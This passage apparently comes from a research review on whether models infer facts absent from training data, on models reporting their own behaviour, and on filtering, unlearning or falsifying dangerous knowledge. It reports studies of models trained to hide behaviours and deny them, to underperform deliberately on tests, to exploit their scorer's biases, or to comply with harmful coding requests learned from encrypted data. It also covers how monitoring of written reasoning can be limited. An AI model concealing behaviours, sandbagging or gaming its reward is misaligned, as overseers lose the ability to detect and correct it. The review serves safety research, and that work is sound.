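A model may also have to use facts learned in training to recognise its own behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation), using invented chatbots like those of Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots, with no examples of their replies. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, the chatbot that answers in German, 49% of the time without samples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It failed with the other two chatbots, Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and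 Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

Developers can also train a model to report more about its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that makes any of the copies describe its own. The method builds on *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), which worked only for narrower sets of behaviours. The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden behaviours they had earlier been trained to deny. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also helped where reading the training data would have revealed little. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests in code,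 from data that was either harmless or encrypted, and the adapter exposed seven of them at least once in five attempts.

The adapter also produces false alarms. With it, two models that deliberately underperform on tests reported doing this or something similar in 33% of their answers, but models that don't deliberately underperform also reported it in 16% of theirs. Another model had been trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 learned behaviours but never mentioned the aim that connected them.

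### Learned but not stated

A model may have learned a fact even if it does not state it when asked, partly because its answers depend on the form of the question. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. The models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions, such as what a person's favourite food is, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would have concluded that the models had not learned the facts.

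A model's behaviour and its description of itself can also change in different directions during training. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. A model already trained on the chatbot descriptions used as many of these words after four rounds as an ordinary GPT-4o did after seven, so it was apparently using what it had learned about Axolotl. But it called itself Axolotl most often around the second round, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the first round, though it still used the vowel words. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions.

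Training can also suppress a model's answers about its own behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues examined two models that never revealed their hidden behaviour, either when asked directly or when researchers deliberately tried to extract it. With the adapter attached, one model described the behaviour in 22% of its answers and the other in 26%.

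## What this means for removing dangerous knowledge from training data

In the city experiment, the hidden city stands in for a dangerous fact, such as a detail of how to make a pathogen. The argument in *Connecting the Dots* that a model may learn such a fact despite filtering has four steps:

1. A developer deletes every statement of the fact from the training data.
2. Other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, still contain indirect evidence for it.
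3. Training combines this evidence, so the model learns the fact anyway.
4. The model can then use the fact, with no written reasoning for anyone to inspect.

The experiments show that training can combine evidence and that models can sometimes use what they infer from it. But the researchers made the data to test this ability, and a real corpus with dangerous material filtered out differs from that data in several ways.

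### From the experiments to a real corpus

How much evidence survives depends on how much the developer deletes. Deleting a whole subject, rather than a single fact, also removes the literature around that fact and leaves only the evidence in documents about other subjects. Some facts may leave no usable evidence. Researchers discovered many facts in biology and chemistry only through long series of experiments, and a model cannot infer an experiment's outcome from documents that have no bearing on it.

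The evidence that remains is also harder to combine. The documents about each hidden city all used the same codename and contained similar questions. A pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, most of them irrelevant to any given fact, and no shared label connects the relevant ones. Treutlein and colleagues said this could make inference harder, but that the greater variety of real text could also help. *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) provides some evidence of the ability beyond text. It found that models trained on images and text can combine image fragments scattered over many training samples, though unreliably.

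The models in the experiments also had concepts for the answers before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mainly links a codename to an existing concept, as Byrnes argued, then a filter that removes a whole subject may leave no concept to link to. This protection is incomplete, because a dangerous fact may be a new combination of ordinary ideas, much as x + 883 combines addition with a familiar kind of number. Deletion also works against inference by making the true answer unfamiliar, since GPT-3.5 tended to choose familiar answers, such as Istanbul when the city was Ankara.

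Finally, the model has to use what it has learned. Making a weapon takes many facts, and models did badly at combining even two when they had learned both during fine-tuning.

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues judged that models were unlikely to infer facts in this way where it would matter for safety. That would take much more complex reasoning than their tasks did, and even on these tasks the results varied a lot between runs and prompts. They expected the ability to improve with scale, because GPT-4 had done better than GPT-3.5 even with training settings chosen using GPT-3.5 alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments and lists as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

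### What filtering achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering biology related to weapons out of training data. Their full pipeline first uses a blocklist to flag documents that contain at least two terms from the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents pass this stage and are not checked further. A small classifier, trained to distinguish the hazardous material from ordinary biology, then decides which flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

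The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8% to 9% of the total.

The researchers tested the models on public questions about harmless biology related to biological weapons, so the scores measure dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where models rated each answer without being shown the others, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. When all the options were shown together, these models scored lower than the model trained on unfiltered data but higher than models treated with the best safeguards applied after training. Filtering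 did not noticeably harm performance in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, over ten times more than models with earlier safeguards. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) experimented on the same models and concluded in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that filtering may contribute little or nothing to this resistance.

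Filtering does not stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, filtered models answered questions about it well, which shows that they could still understand text about the facts the filter had removed.

The chance-level scores are the most important result for the argument about deleted facts, because they show that these models did not learn enough from whatever evidence survived the filter to answer the questions. But the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test, where guessing gives 25%. A model that learns so little from explicit statements is unlikely to infer much from hints, so a larger model might do better.

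### Missed text or inference

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages. In one version, called masking, the model still read these tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced the tokens, so the model neither read them nor learned to predict them.

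With removal, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did at most slightly worse in biology. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

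If a model trained on filtered data still knows something about the removed subject, the filter may have missed text that states it, or the model may have inferred it from text that does not. A better classifier can catch the missed text, but it will not flag documents that contain nothing recognisable as the subject.

When a filter misses some text, a model that learns from it can easily seem to have inferred what the text says. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that could produce some French although its training documents were in English. It learned this from short French phrases in some of those documents, not by working out French from English.

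Missed text is probably the more common cause, because even good filters make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Catching the last 2% would mean discarding even more harmless text. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

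They also recognise that some text can improve a medical capability without containing the medical knowledge their classifier looks for, a problem that better labels would not solve. They worry that masking in particular might let a model learn about medical words from the surrounding text, and cite *Connecting the Dots*. Their results fit this concern, since models needed about four times as much fine-tuning to recover medical knowledge after removal as after masking. But the masked models had read the medical text throughout training, so this does not show that a model can infer facts from documents that never state them.

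Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the token-level study was designed to test for inference. A direct test would compare two models whose training data never states a particular fact, with indirect evidence for the fact in only one model's data. If only that model learned the fact, it must have inferred it. Researchers could run this test safely by mixing evidence for invented facts, such as the identity of a hidden city, into ordinary pretraining text.

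Even a perfect filter would leave the question open. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model of training in which a safe dataset and a harmful dataset, D_H, are independent random samples. If the filter removes all of D_H, the trained weights Θ satisfy

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The equation means that the weights contain no information about which particular documents were in the harmful sample. The model may still have learned about the harmful task from the safe data. In the city experiment, a developer could delete documents that call City 50337 Paris. The weights would then contain no information about how those documents were worded, but the model could still learn the city's identity from the distances.

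### Using the unwanted text in training

Two newer methods use the unwanted documents during training instead of discarding them all. Shilov and colleagues confine the knowledge to a reserved set of the model's parameters. Documents labelled as being on the unwanted subject can change only these parameters, which are set to zero after training. Unlabelled documents can change the whole model, but those on the unwanted subject turn out to change mainly the reserved parameters, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does.

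They tested it by trying to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, but it took about 6% more compute to reach that level. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

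*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models and subjects, and predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions about weapons-related biology.

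Glarou and Jaggi point out that however carefully a developer filters the training documents, a model may learn about the unwanted subject from those that remain. Suppression could in principle counter this, because it acts on what the model has learned, whatever the source. In their experiments, suppression made models worse at medicine in general, not only on the documents used for suppression. Confining knowledge to reserved parameters might also capture some inferred facts, if the evidence for them changes the same parameters as explicit text does. But both studies measured knowledge of a broad subject, so they do not show what happens to a fact that the remaining text only implies.

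### Removing the evidence

The simplest reply to the argument is to remove the whole subject, which also removes most of the evidence. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works better for entire fields of science or engineering than for niche topics within them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds it more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. We would expect this if related text helps a model fill in what is missing, but it would also happen if filters miss more text on narrow topics.

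Removing dangerous knowledge from training data also removes useful knowledge. A model that knows nothing about virology cannot help with vaccines, and Casper and colleagues note that attack and defence are hard to separate in cybersecurity. If a developer needs to keep most of a subject, the training data will still contain evidence for its dangerous parts.

A more precise approach is to delete only the documents that let a model infer the dangerous fact. Influence functions can help find them by estimating how a model's output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. But before tracing a fact's sources, a developer has to know which fact to look for and usually has to train a model that has learned it.

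Influence scores have had mixed success as a guide to what to delete. *Concept Influence* (2026) traced a harmful trait that a model had learned in fine-tuning to a small number of examples, and could weaken the trait by removing them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes a case in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. Targeting individual tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

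Inferred facts are likely to be hard to remove this way, because no small group of documents is responsible for them. About 5,000 documents gave evidence of where City 50337 was. If a developer deleted 90% of them, the remaining 500 or so would in principle still be enough to identify it as Paris. A real model uses evidence less efficiently, so deleting fewer documents might prevent the inference, but deleting only the few most influential ones probably would not.

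### Removing the fact afterwards

Unlearning removes a chosen fact from a trained model. Unlike filtering, it can target an inferred fact without anyone finding the evidence for it in the training data. The developer still has to know that the model has learned the fact, and current methods of detecting this are unreliable.

The model may also be able to work the fact out again from what it still knows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, defined a stricter goal. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of logical rules. Unlearning a fact k is deep if

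k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω is the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. To forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, for example, a model must also forget either that her husband is Xavier Ross or that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

The researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 48 rules and 400 family relationships among invented people. The methods could remove a chosen fact, but even when it was the only target, they either left enough information to deduce it or erased more than 20% of unrelated facts.

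Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a more selective method and tested it on newer models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. It searches for chains of facts that lead to the target fact, then picks the facts whose removal would break every chain it has found with the least damage to the model's other knowledge. Removing these facts along with the target made the target much harder to recover than removing it alone, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact.

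These methods deal with deduction, in which a few stated facts together imply another, so removing one of those facts is enough to block the inference. With inductive evidence, hundreds of observations each give a little support, and any few dozen may be enough to infer the fact. A model that kept such observations after unlearning could perhaps infer the fact again, but it would have to recall and combine many of them. GPT-3.5 could not identify the hidden cities even with 200 documents in its prompt, at least when it did not write out its reasoning.

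### False facts and written reasoning

Developers could also try to replace a dangerous fact with a false one. In *Deluding AIs*, Evans considers giving models false information about how to make weapons, but points out that this may fail if a model notices that the information contradicts other training data, or recognises the documents that contain it as fake. A model that can spot the contradiction through out-of-context reasoning, without writing anything down, may never believe the false claim. Evans thought that models would probably struggle beyond two steps of such reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra can now manage about four or five in simple factual questions.

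O'Brien and colleagues tried this approach with little success. They had a language model rewrite documents about hazardous biology to include errors, then added the results to the training data of filtered models. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents focused the models on biology in a way that improved their guesses, and that the errors were too inconsistent to produce a coherent false belief. They did not report that the models had identified the errors as false.

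A capable model may also reconstruct a missing fact by reasoning in writing when someone asks for it. Filtering cannot rule this out, and the problem grows as models become better at science. Unlearning faces the same problem, and *REDaCT* (2026) holds that it should prevent models from indirectly reconstructing forgotten information in their written reasoning. But written reasoning is easier to observe than inference during training. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to detect it. Such monitoring works only while the model needs to write its reasoning down and the developer can read it, and the developer cannot read it when others run the model on their own computers.
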